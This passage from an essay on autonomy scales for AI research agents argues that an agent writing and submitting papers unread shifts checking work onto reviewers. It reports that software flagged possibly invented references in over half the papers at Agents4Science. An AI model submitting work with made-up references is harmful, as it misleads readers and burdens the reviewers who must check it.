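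When research can't be checked easily and reliably, removing people from a project may only move their work to someone else. An author who lets an agent write and submit a paper unread saves a day, but a reviewer may spend longer finding the mistakes because they never saw the experiments. Bianchi and colleagues' software flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the papers at Agents4Science, and someone would have to look up each flagged reference. In work by Kirgis and colleagues, experts took days to grade a paper in depth. A scale that counts human involvement only until the paper is finished would give the author's agent a higher level because the author skipped the checks, even if people spent more time on the research in total.
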